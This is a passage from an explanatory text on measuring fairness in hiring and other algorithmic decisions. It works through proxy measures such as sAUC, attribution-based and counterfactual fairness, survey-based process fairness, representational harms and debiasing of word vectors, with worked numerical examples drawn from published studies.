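sAUC = 0.64 + ½ × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.80.

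Several proxies together reveal more about group membership than each does alone. If the file also lists a hobby that 80% of group B and 20% of group A have, and the hobby is independent of postcode within each group, the sAUC rises to about 0.90. A CV contains hundreds of such clues, most of them much weaker.

The auditor can compute sAUC before anyone has trained the hiring system, because the calculation uses neither the target nor the decisions. This makes sAUC a convenient early warning, but it describes only the files. The result would be the same whether the employer chose applicants at random or rejected everyone from the postcode.

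### Bias in the target and bias added by the system

A developer may also want to know whether the target is biased, for example because managers underrate one group. Ground truth regression uses the same equation as the regression for outcome fairness, except that p is the probability that a person's target is positive and x stands for all the other features. Suppose that among employees with the same degree and experience, managers rate 60% of those from group A as good performers and 50% of those from group B. The odds are 1.5 and 1, so β = log(1/1.5) = −0.41.

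A coefficient like this is a reason to look into the ratings, but it doesn't prove that they are biased. The managers may be underrating group B, or the groups may differ in something relevant that isn't in the file, such as the quality of their training. The regression can also miss bias. If x includes last year's ratings by the same managers, those ratings may already contain the bias, and β could be close to zero.

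Mutual information amplification compares the system with its target. It uses the quantity introduced for accuracy fairness, the number of bits by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another:

MIA = MI(decision, group) − MI(target, group).

For the 200 applications in the example, learning whether the system selected someone removes 0.024 bits of uncertainty about that person's group. Learning whether the person is qualified removes 0.073 bits. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives about −0.05, so the decisions reveal less about group membership than the qualifications do, because the system's errors blur the difference between the groups. If the system had selected 50% of group A and only 10% of group B, the first figure would be 0.147 bits and the result +0.07, meaning that the system would have exaggerated the difference in the target.

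The measure uses the target as its benchmark, so a system that exactly reproduces the managers' prejudices scores zero. It also doesn't show which group has the advantage. Fabris and colleagues class it as a process measure because it concerns information about sensitive attributes, although it depends on the decisions and so overlaps with demographic parity.

### Removing proxies from résumés

An obvious remedy for a high sAUC is to remove the proxies. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried this on 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. Men and women often apply for different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess, so the researchers paired each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same degree and field of study and similar skills and experience. This left 348,000 résumés. They then removed more and more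 clues to gender and measured how well a classifier could still guess it.

| What they removed | Classifier | sAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and web links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as above | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.78 |
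| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

Deleting names, which is what many people mean by an anonymous application, removed only a small part of the information about gender. Among the most revealing words left were "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley" (a women's college) for women. Another technique, removing gender from word vectors, barely helped. The table also shows that sAUC depends on the classifier. It was 0.75 with simple word counts and 0.82 with a language model on the same résumés, so a low value may only mean that the auditor used a weak classifier.

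Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening algorithm to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could remove words until the sAUC was about 0.7 without making these predictions worse. Removing more words did make them worse, and by the time gender was almost impossible to guess, the screening algorithm was useless.

These results probably overstate how much gender information the deletions removed. The researchers kept using a gender classifier trained on the fuller résumés, but a new one trained on the shortened résumés could have learned to rely on the remaining clues. On the other hand, the drop in the screening algorithm's performance may matter less than it seems. The algorithm was meant to predict the firms' own callbacks, so if recruiters had favoured men, an algorithm that could no longer detect gender would have predicted their choices less accurately partly because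 it was fairer.

### Removing proxies from video interviews

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with automated video interviews. They recruited 733 people, mostly students, who recorded answers to six questions for an imaginary management job. Trained raters, usually four per person, judged how employable each participant was. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost the same average rating, so that any gap in the system's selections would come from the model rather than the ratings.

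They trained models to predict the ratings from the words people used, the sound of their voices, their facial expressions and movements, or all of these together. To remove proxies, they trained a separate model to guess gender, deleted the ten features that helped it most, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. The table shows the results before and after these deletions. Accuracy is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The selection ratio compares the two genders' selection rates if an employer took the top 10%.

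| Features | sAUC | Accuracy | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.73 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.99 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.11 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Face and movement | 0.79 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| All three | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

With all three kinds of features, the removal brought the average selection ratio above the four-fifths line and closed a gap in accuracy between men and women. It also reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth. The average is over 100 runs, and the ratio varied a good deal between them, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so an employer that trained a single model could have ended up on either side of the line.

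A model may not use the information about gender that can be recovered from its inputs. Before proxies were removed, the model trained on voice recordings had a selection ratio of 0.87, even though the recordings revealed gender almost perfectly because men's and women's voices differ in pitch. The model trained on faces had a much worse ratio, 0.52, although faces revealed less about gender. An auditor who ranked these models by sAUC would have put the voice model last. Removing proxies helped only where the selections had been quite unequal.

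Booth and colleagues also tried standardizing every feature separately for men and women, which should make the two groups look alike. For words it did the opposite, raising the sAUC from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because most people never use most words. Standardizing turns a count of zero into one number for men and a slightly different number for women, so each zero reveals the person's gender. The technique would also be risky for an American employer, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed adjusting test scores by group.

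### When a proxy is also a qualification

Some proxies are good reasons for a decision. Booth and colleagues give the example of a warehouse job that requires lifting heavy objects. Strength is relevant to the job but also correlates with sex, so a system that uses it will favour men even without data on applicants' sex. Under Title VII, the employer could defend this as a necessity of the job. sAUC does not distinguish strength from predictors of sex that are irrelevant to the job.

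Whenever base rates differ between groups, being qualified is a proxy for group membership. In the example with 200 applications, half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. A classifier given only whether each applicant is qualified could predict their group with an AUC of 0.65, so any file that reveals who is qualified must have an sAUC of at least 0.65. An employer that required an sAUC of 0.5 would have to discard information about the qualifications it was looking for. The auditor has to decide which proxies are legitimate, which is the same judgement that conditional outcome measures require.

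Deleting the sensitive attribute can also make predictions worse for one of the groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) recounts an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering, while the most talented people in the rest of the population go into finance.

For example, suppose 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and half of each group studied finance and half engineering. In group A, 80% of the finance graduates and 20% of the engineers are qualified. In group B, these percentages are reversed. An employer who ignores group membership finds that 74% of all finance graduates are qualified, compared with 26% of engineers, and so selects the finance graduates. This is the right decision for 80% of group A but only 20% of group B. An employer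 who considered group membership could select finance graduates from group A and engineers from group B, and make the right decision for 80% of each group.

The sAUC in this case is 0.5, the ideal value, because finance graduates make up half of each group. So a decision rule can work very badly for one group even when group membership can't be predicted from a file. The example is extreme, but milder versions occur whenever a feature has different meanings in different groups. An accuracy measure would detect the problem.

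### Comparing the reasons for similar people

An auditor has to examine the decision rule to find out whether a system treats groups differently. Modern systems are usually too complicated to read directly, so researchers use attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular score. The most common, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

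Suppose a bank's average credit score is 0.50 and one applicant scores 0.70. The system uses only her income and her debt. It would give her 0.75 based on income alone and 0.35 based on debt alone. Adding income first raises the score by 0.25 (from 0.50 to 0.75), and adding it after debt raises the score by 0.35 (from 0.35 to 0.70). SHAP averages these two increases, so income contributes +0.30. By the same method, debt contributes −0.10, and the two contributions add up to the 0.20 by which she exceeds the average.

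Now suppose a man from another group has the same income and debt, but his contributions are +0.20 for income and −0.15 for debt. (For simplicity, this leaves out any contribution from group membership.) He scores 0.55. If the bank lends to everyone above 0.50, both applicants get the loan and an outcome measure shows nothing wrong. But the system rewarded her more for the same income and penalized him more for the same debt. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use a similar pair of loan applicants to argue that a system can satisfy the usual outcome criteria while reasoning differently about different groups.

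One can measure the disparity by adding up the differences between the two sets of contributions, which here gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) introduced a more elaborate measure for whole groups. The auditor picks 100 pairs of people, matching a member of one group with the most similar member of the other, and computes the contributions for each person. A statistical test then compares the two groups' contributions, and its p-value is the fairness score. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of different reasoning, and a score near 0 means it found strong evidence of it.

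A p-value is an awkward choice here because it depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. With enough pairs, even a trivial difference would produce a score near zero.

The comparison can also miss proxies. Two people who match on every feature will usually have the same postcode, so the postcode contributes about equally to both scores. A system that rejects everyone from one district treats matched pairs alike and can pass the test, even if the groups are spread very unevenly across the city.

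Attributions may also be wrong or deliberately misleading. Methods such as SHAP probe a system with artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can build a system that recognizes those inputs and behaves well only on them. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no one can ever certify a process as fair using explanations produced after the fact. That seems right for an outside auditor who can only query the system, but an honest developer who has the code can still learn something useful from such explanations.

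### Fair reasoning with unequal outcomes

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much fair reasoning affects the fairness of outcomes. They used small neural networks on seven datasets, including COMPAS, census incomes and bar exam results. One dataset was synthetic, and they had resampled three of the others to make them more unequal. They trained each network in the ordinary way and then again with a penalty whenever the features' contributions to the decision differed between a person and the most similar person in the other group.

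With the penalty, the average process score rose from 0.16 to 0.92. The average gap in the rate of positive predictions fell from 19 percentage points to 12, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The gap shrank from 20 points to 6 on the bar exam data, but it grew from 24 points to 26 on COMPAS, even though the process score there reached 0.98.

To separate the effects of the data from those of the process, the researchers also transformed the data to remove information about the sensitive attribute, and deliberately trained some networks to reason unfairly. The table shows the range of gaps across the seven datasets.

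| Data | Reasoning | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Fair | 0 to 5 points |
| Biased | Fair | 0 to 26 points |
| Corrected | Deliberately unfair | 12 to 47 points |
| Biased | Deliberately unfair | 15 to 34 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that unfair reasoning affects outcomes more than biased data does. The comparison is not quite even, because they chose how unfair to make the networks and could have made them less so. Their results show more clearly that a fair process doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. In the COMPAS data, the recorded rates of reoffending differed by 13 points between the groups, and the predictions of the network with almost perfectly fair reasoning differed by twice as much. Yes-or-no predictions can widen a gap in this way when many people in one group fall just above the threshold and many in the other fall just below it.

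The researchers then used three standard methods to train networks to equalize the rates of positive predictions between groups. The gaps shrank, but the process scores stayed near zero or fell. The attributions showed that the networks had learned to favour the disadvantaged group, and this second error offset the bias in the data.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether the ratings are accurate. If managers have underrated group B, a bonus for its members may bring the scores closer to the truth, but the attribution measure would still count it as unfair. If the ratings are accurate, the bonus gives some people an advantage over others with the same record. Wang and colleagues would prefer to correct the data first and then train a system with fair reasoning, which avoids the dilemma only if one knows how to correct the data. For the real datasets, they removed everything related to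 the sensitive attribute, which would also remove legitimate qualifications that correlate with it.

### Counterfactual fairness

Attribution measures compare different people. Counterfactual fairness compares one person with herself as she would have been in another group. A system satisfies it if, for every person with features x and sensitive attribute s, and every possible decision y,

P(decision with S set to s is y | x, s) = P(decision with S set to s′ is y | x, s),

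where s′ is any other value of the attribute. Changing the entry for sex in her file is not enough, because her sex may have affected other things in the file as well. As Bian and You explain, the definition needs a causal model, which consists of background factors that nothing else in the model affects, the observed features, and equations that show how each feature depends on the others.

Suppose that, in the model, men do as many years of paid work as they would have done without caring duties, and women do three fewer. A woman applies with five years of work. The auditor first infers the background factor from her record: she would have worked eight years without caring duties. The auditor then changes the applicant's sex in the model and calculates the new record, which is also eight years. Finally, the auditor applies the hiring rule to both records. If the employer requires six years,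 the applicant fails as a woman but would have passed as a man, so the rule is not counterfactually fair, even if the employer never sees anyone's sex.

The employer could satisfy the criterion by adding three years to every woman's record, but it would need to know which applicants are women. Deleting the sensitive attribute, which is supposed to protect applicants, would make this adjustment impossible.

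Whether the rule is fair depends on the causal model. Women in this field may have shorter records only because more of them applied straight after graduating, with their sex having no effect on how long they worked. In that model, changing the applicant's sex leaves her record at five years, so the rule is fair. Data on only each person's sex and years of work would fit both models equally well, so the auditor needs other evidence to choose between them, such as work histories or a study of who takes parental leave.

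The definition also treats every effect of the sensitive attribute as illegitimate, including the effect of sex on strength in the warehouse example. Some researchers have proposed a version that blocks only certain causal paths. An auditor could allow sex to affect the decision through strength but not through career breaks. Another version requires the prediction to stay the same if someone changes only a proxy, such as a person's postcode. These versions fit more cases, but somebody has to decide which paths or proxies to forbid, and people may disagree about that as much as about the causal model.

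### Which grounds people accept

Another way to judge the grounds of a decision is to ask people about them. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues suggested this in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* and developed it into a measure in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). The process fairness of a system is the share of people who consider every feature it uses fair. If 90 out of 100 people accept the use of earlier offences, 60 accept age, and 55 accept both, a system that uses both scores 0.55. Adding a feature can never raise the score. A system that uses no features scores 1, but it can only treat everyone alike or decide at random.

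People may change their minds about a feature when they learn what it does, so there are two further versions of the measure. One counts the people who accept a feature if it makes predictions more accurate. The other counts those who accept it even if it makes the system more likely to wrongly label members of one group as high-risk.

They put these questions to American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each of two datasets, 200 people answered yes or no for every feature. One dataset had nine features, including race and sex, for predicting whether defendants in Broward County would reoffend. The other had 30 features for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. The researchers then searched for sets of features that had high approval and gave accurate predictions. They found that sets with high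 approval also led to fairly equal error rates, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

A second project examined why people object to a feature. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in autumn 2017 about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects for bail decisions. Each came with a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire, such as "Do you think that a hungry person has a right to steal?" Respondents rated how fair it was to use each kind of information on a seven-point scale, and a majority considered five of the ten unfair to use.

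The researchers had drawn up eight properties that might explain these judgements:

- whether the information is reliable
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether it reflects a person's own choices
- whether it causes reoffending
- whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle
- whether using it leads to unequal outcomes for different groups
- whether it results from belonging to a sensitive group

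In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers, and reliability and causing reoffending in more than 40% each. The two properties most closely related to discrimination, unequal outcomes and the influence of group membership, did not significantly improve predictions of people's fairness judgements after accounting for the other six. At least in this survey, the public's idea of a fair process seems closely related to the quality of the evidence, which neither sAUC nor attribution measures address.

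People disagreed about many of the features, but they seemed to reason in similar ways. A single simple model could predict with over 85% accuracy whether someone would call a feature fair, based on their ratings of the eight properties. The researchers concluded that most of the disagreement was about facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes a person more likely to reoffend. If so, better evidence might settle some of it. But people's views about fairness could also shape their ratings. Someone who already dislikes a question about unpaid bills may call it irrelevant for that reason, and data would then do little to change their mind.

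Defendants or judges might also answer differently from online workers, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't claim that online workers are the right people to ask. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* raises the more basic objection that approval of the features does not show whether the system uses them fairly. Most people might accept the use of earlier offences, but few would accept a rule that counted each offence twice for Black defendants. The survey measure gives a system with that rule the same score as one without it.

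Researchers who study hiring have mostly relied on sAUC instead. Fabris and colleagues call for more work on what process fairness means in hiring, and leave open whether to quantify it.

### Whether process measures are robust to biased data

Wu and colleagues argue that process fairness is robust to model errors and biased data because it does not depend on a system's outputs. This is true of some measures in a narrow sense. If managers underrate half the good workers in group B, the target is wrong, but the sAUC stays the same because the auditor never uses the target. The share of people who think it fair to consider work experience doesn't change either.

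Other process measures are not robust even in this sense. Ground truth regression and mutual information amplification both use the target. Attribution measures describe a trained system, which has learned from whatever data the developer had. The two further survey measures depend on how a feature changes accuracy or error rates, so mistakes in the target can affect them too. Even sAUC relies on records of people's groups, which may be incomplete, as they were in Barcelona.

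Biased data can also make a system less fair without changing how it scores on a fairness measure. Suppose an employer trains two systems on the same files, one with honest ratings and the other with ratings from prejudiced managers. The sAUC and the public's approval of the features would be the same for both systems, because neither measure uses the ratings, even if the second system rejected far more good applicants from group B.

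Even perfectly accurate records would not solve the problem. If members of group B went to worse schools, a system that used only test results, and applied them in the same way to everyone, would pass the attribution test and probably win public approval. The difference in schooling would still lead to a difference in jobs, which is unjust on the broader views of equal opportunity but not on the narrow one.

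## Representational fairness: stereotypes in text, images and learned representations

Representational fairness measures assess how a text, an image or a model depicts a group, so an auditor can use them even when nobody is being selected or rejected. Examples include a job advertisement that may discourage people from applying and a picture library that shows every nurse as a woman.

### Three meanings of "representation"

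Researchers use the word "representation" in three ways. It can mean a group's share of the people selected, as in "women are under-represented on the shortlist". Skew at k and similar measures of those shares belong to outcome fairness. In machine learning, a representation is a vector, the list of numbers that a model uses to encode a word, an image or a person. In everyday speech, it is the way a text or picture portrays a group.

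Representational fairness concerns how text and images portray groups of people, and whether the vectors a model learns encode stereotypes about them. A company brochure could picture equal numbers of men and women but show all the men giving presentations and all the women taking notes. An auditor can see this problem by looking at the brochure, but finding a stereotype in vectors requires other methods, because it isn't visible in a list of, say, 300 numbers.

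*Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of these harms to a 2017 talk by Kate Crawford, who researches the social effects of AI. Crawford's example was a system that represents Black people as inherently more criminal. On this view, the representation is harmful even if no employer uses it to decide whom to hire.

### Scoring a job advertisement

The only representational measure that Fabris and colleagues found in hiring research is the gender bias score, which they take from *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* (Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues, 2022). The auditor starts with a list of words that people associate with men's or women's roles at work, then counts the masculine words (m) and feminine words (f) in the advertisement:

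score = sign(m − f) · max{(m − f)/m, (f − m)/f}.

With 6 masculine and 3 feminine words, the two fractions are 3/6 = 0.5 and −3/3 = −1. The larger is 0.5, and the sign is positive because there are more masculine words, so the score is +0.5. If the counts were reversed, the score would be −0.5, and if they were equal, it would be zero.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two counts. An advertisement with two masculine words and one feminine word also scores +0.5, although a reader might not notice any slant. An employer could bring the first advertisement's score to zero by adding three feminine words and keeping all six masculine ones. Because the auditor only counts words, "no leadership experience needed" adds to the masculine total if "leadership" is on the list.

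The score matters mainly if wording affects who applies. Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay found in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011) that advertisements in male-dominated occupations used more masculine words. In their experiments, women found jobs less appealing when the advertisements contained these words, mainly because they expected not to fit in rather than because they doubted their skills.

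People may still apply for a job they find less appealing. Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho studied online recruitment in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023) and found that gendered wording had a negligible practical effect on who applied. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the idea behind the score better than it supports rewriting advertisements to attract more women.

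Other parts of an advertisement may matter more. Fabris and colleagues cite research which found that unrealistic job requirements discouraged applicants, especially those from vulnerable groups, and that mentioning community outreach attracted minority applicants. The gender bias score would not detect either of these.

### Scoring generated text and images

AI-generated text and images are harder to score than advertisements because the same prompt can produce a different output each time. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes three approaches.

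The simplest way to measure stereotyping is to count how often a neutral word appears with each group. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for 100 stories about an engineer, and the engineer is "he" in 85 of them and "she" in 15. The same method works for generated pictures of engineers, though someone has to judge each figure's gender from appearance alone. The auditor also has to choose a standard of comparison. If 15% of real engineers are women, the stories match the workforce but are far from an even split.

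An auditor can also change one detail of the input and compare the results. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in a pronoun, and a second model scores the answers for tone, level of detail or the actions they describe. To test an image captioning system, the auditor uses pairs of pictures that show people of different sexes or ethnicities doing the same thing. If the system captions one picture "a doctor talking to a patient" and the other "a woman talking to a patient", it has left out the woman's profession.

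The comparison depends on the quality of both the scoring model and the test sentences. Truong and colleagues cite research in which tools for detecting toxic language ignored dialect and cultural context, and flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other speech. They also report that some widely used sets of test sentences contain typing errors or change several things at once. With such sentences, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with the group.

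The third approach is to check the output against a list of derogatory or stereotyped words and count the matches for each group. This takes little computation, but it misses any stereotype expressed in ordinary words.

Positive stereotypes are also a concern. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "Asians are good at math", which a tool that detects only hostility would miss. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), which examines databases of common-sense knowledge, distinguishes prejudice (negative statements about a group) from favouritism (positive ones). It helps to report the two separately, because a group with 40% positive and 40% negative statements would have the same average score as a group with only neutral ones.

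### What an utterance does to a group

All these scores assume that we know which outputs are harmful. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Corvi, Washington and colleagues tried to define these harms more precisely, using the idea from the philosophy of language that people do things by saying things. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says certain words, makes a request by saying them, and usually gets the salt as a result.

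Corvi and colleagues divide a chatbot's output into the same three parts: its words, the act it performs, and its effects on the world. They count an effect as a representational harm if it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Three types of act have this effect.

| Type of act | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
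| Stereotyping | Treats members of a group as alike and different from other people, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member | Describing all members of a group as having a trait, or telling them they should have it |
| Demeaning | Sets a group apart in a way that lowers its standing, without making a trait the mark of a genuine member | Using slurs, comparing a group to animals or children, reducing people to their bodies |
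| Erasing | Ignores socially important differences between people | Denying that a group exists, playing down its persecution |

The taxonomy divides these types into 36 narrower patterns, of which 4 are stereotyping, 20 demeaning and 12 erasing. Some of the patterns involve praise, which a classifier that looked for negative sentiment would miss. For example, praising a group for being brave in the face of adversity counts as demeaning because it reduces its members to a single admirable quality.

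Corvi and colleagues used their scheme to compare three earlier taxonomies, and found that they differed on what kind of thing a representational harm is. One covers only psychological effects, such as stress or a changed sense of identity. Another lists stereotyping alongside people's reduced ability to take part in public debate. An auditor can look for stereotyping in a system's output, but measuring participation in public debate requires studying people over time. A taxonomy for image tagging suggests that labelling people without their consent can lead to representational harms. Corvi and colleagues think the reverse, that people lose the chance to define themselves because a system has described them as members of a group.

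Corvi and colleagues' scheme makes it clearer what an auditor is measuring, but people can still disagree about what is harmful. One of the erasing patterns is to say that a group should not get special treatment. Someone who takes the narrow view of equal opportunity might agree that a sentence fits this pattern but deny that it does any harm. Corvi and colleagues also hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy when the system produces it, so counting such outputs can't show how much they change people's beliefs.

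The scheme also covers only single utterances, so it would miss the pattern in the 100 stories about engineers. The 85 stories in which the engineer is a man may together amount to a stereotype, even though none of them is one on its own. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address such distributions, or images.

Truong and colleagues say the auditor should answer three questions before choosing a metric: what benefit or harm the output brings, which characteristics should make no difference to who receives it, and which may make a difference. For the engineer stories, the harm might be that girls who read them come to think of engineering as a job for men. In that case, matching the current workforce would not justify the 85 to 15 split. The same split may be acceptable if the stories are meant to illustrate a report on today's engineers.

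Another option is to ask people what they find harmful. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) reports experiments on how people react to a system's errors. In one, participants rated their own discomfort and also the harm to society, which let them object on behalf of a group they did not belong to. The two ratings were extremely closely correlated. Perhaps people who feel uncomfortable also see a wider harm, or perhaps the questions did not get them to think about the two separately.

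### Associations in word vectors

A model's vectors can also contain stereotypes. Developers make word vectors by running a program over a large amount of text. The program assigns similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

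Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's unconscious associations. Participants sort words as fast as they can, and most are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted this test to vectors by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. They called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), where an "embedding" is a learned vector.

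The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and families. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B.

The effect size compares the two sets of names:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

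Here is a made-up example with four names.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Paul | 0.27 | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Joan | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The average association is 0.08 for the men's names and −0.06 for the women's, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four associations, 0.073, gives an effect size of about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

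To test whether chance could explain the difference, the tester splits the names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the two sets differ by more than the original sets do. With eight names of each gender, there are 12,870 possible splits.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a standard set of word vectors based on 840 billion words and other tokens from the web. For eight men's names and eight women's names, the effect size for career and family words was 1.81, and fewer than one in a thousand random divisions of the names produced a larger difference. To check the method, they also compared flowers with insects and found that flowers were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

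The vectors also contained accurate information. For 50 occupations, the association of the job title with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. This makes the results harder to judge. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues see prejudice as a kind of bias that one can identify only by its harmful consequences, so no calculation on the vectors alone could separate it from ordinary knowledge about the world. (Whether biased vectors lead to biased decisions is a separate question.)

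### Removing a gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. In the vectors it used, which were based on Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "woman" was similar to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

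Bolukbasi and colleagues found that much of the information about gender lay along one direction, which they estimated from pairs such as "she" and "he". Of the occupations they looked at, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest toward "he". To remove the stereotypes, they subtracted the part of each vector that lies along this direction. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, the new vector for a word w is

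w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖,

where the division restores the vector's length to 1. They left words such as "mother" and "queen" alone because gender is part of their meaning. They also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

Suppose vectors have only three numbers, and the first is the gender direction, with negative values toward "she". Let "nurse" be (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" be (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The subtraction sets the first number in both vectors to zero, and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Neither word now leans toward "she", but their similarity has fallen only from 0.87 to 0.80 because their other two numbers are still similar.

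Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed the same effect on a large scale. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly toward "he" and the 500 toward "she", and sorted them automatically into two clusters by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words and tested whether it could predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

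| Test | Original vectors | After removing the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the words' original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |

WEAT also still detected associations between names and stereotyped words. A different method trains new vectors with most of the gender information in a single number, which developers can discard. It did no better overall. Clusters of its vectors matched the original lean for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was correct for 96.5%. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

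Some of the gender information that survived may be legitimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to reduce gender associations among neutral words while preserving the links between words about fashion or football. These aims conflict, because if fashion words stay close together and most of them used to lean toward "she", a program can still sort them by gender. Removing this information completely would also remove some of the words' meaning.

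The résumé experiment by Parasurama and Sedoc is a more direct test for hiring. After they deleted names, gendered words and hobbies, a classifier using ordinary word vectors could guess an applicant's gender with an sAUC of 0.68. With the vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction, the sAUC was 0.67. Among people who had applied for the same job, the sAUC fell from 0.65 to 0.64. A screening system using the corrected vectors would have had almost as much information about gender as one using the ordinary vectors.

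### Stereotyping as a pull toward one member

Vectors can represent people as well as words, and Abbasi and colleagues used this to describe stereotyping mathematically. In their model, an observer has one typical member of a group in mind, the exemplar, and sees every other member as closer to the exemplar than they are. If p is a person's true position and c is the exemplar's, the observer sees the person at

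p′ = (1 − α)p + αc.

The number α measures the strength of the stereotype. At 0 the observer sees everyone accurately, and at 1 everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar.

Suppose three members of a group have scores of 40, 60 and 80 for mathematical ability, the exemplar has 90, and α is 0.5. The observer sees scores of 65, 75 and 85. The average has risen from 60 to 75, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores has halved. The person with 40 may benefit from the mistake, but the observer underestimates how much the three people differ. This shift toward the exemplar may affect only some features, so the same observer might judge everyone's sporting ability correctly.

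Abbasi and colleagues also discuss a version of stereotyping from earlier research that exaggerates a real difference between groups. Suppose 10% of a group and 5% of everyone else have a criminal record. The ratio of the group's share to everyone else's is 2 for having a record and about 0.95 for not having one. In this model, the observer multiplies each of the group's true shares by its ratio raised to some power, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With a power of 2, the observer believes that 33% of the group have criminal records, more than three times the true share.

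If an employer or a police force records people in this distorted way, the errors pass into any system trained on the records. Abbasi and colleagues show that these errors can change a classifier's results and a regression's coefficients, and argue that they can make a clustering algorithm more likely to group people by ethnicity.

Undoing the distortion requires knowing what the group was like before it. Abbasi and colleagues assume that, without stereotyping, the two groups would have had the same distribution. In the mathematics example, if the other group has an average of 60 and twice the spread of the observed scores, the halved spread gives α = 0.5. The shift in the average from 60 to 75 then gives an exemplar of 90, and one can recover the original scores. But if the groups really do differ, the same calculation will remove a true difference. Abbasi and colleagues concede that their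 assumption does not always hold, since women are on average shorter than men.

### Word lists tied to one culture

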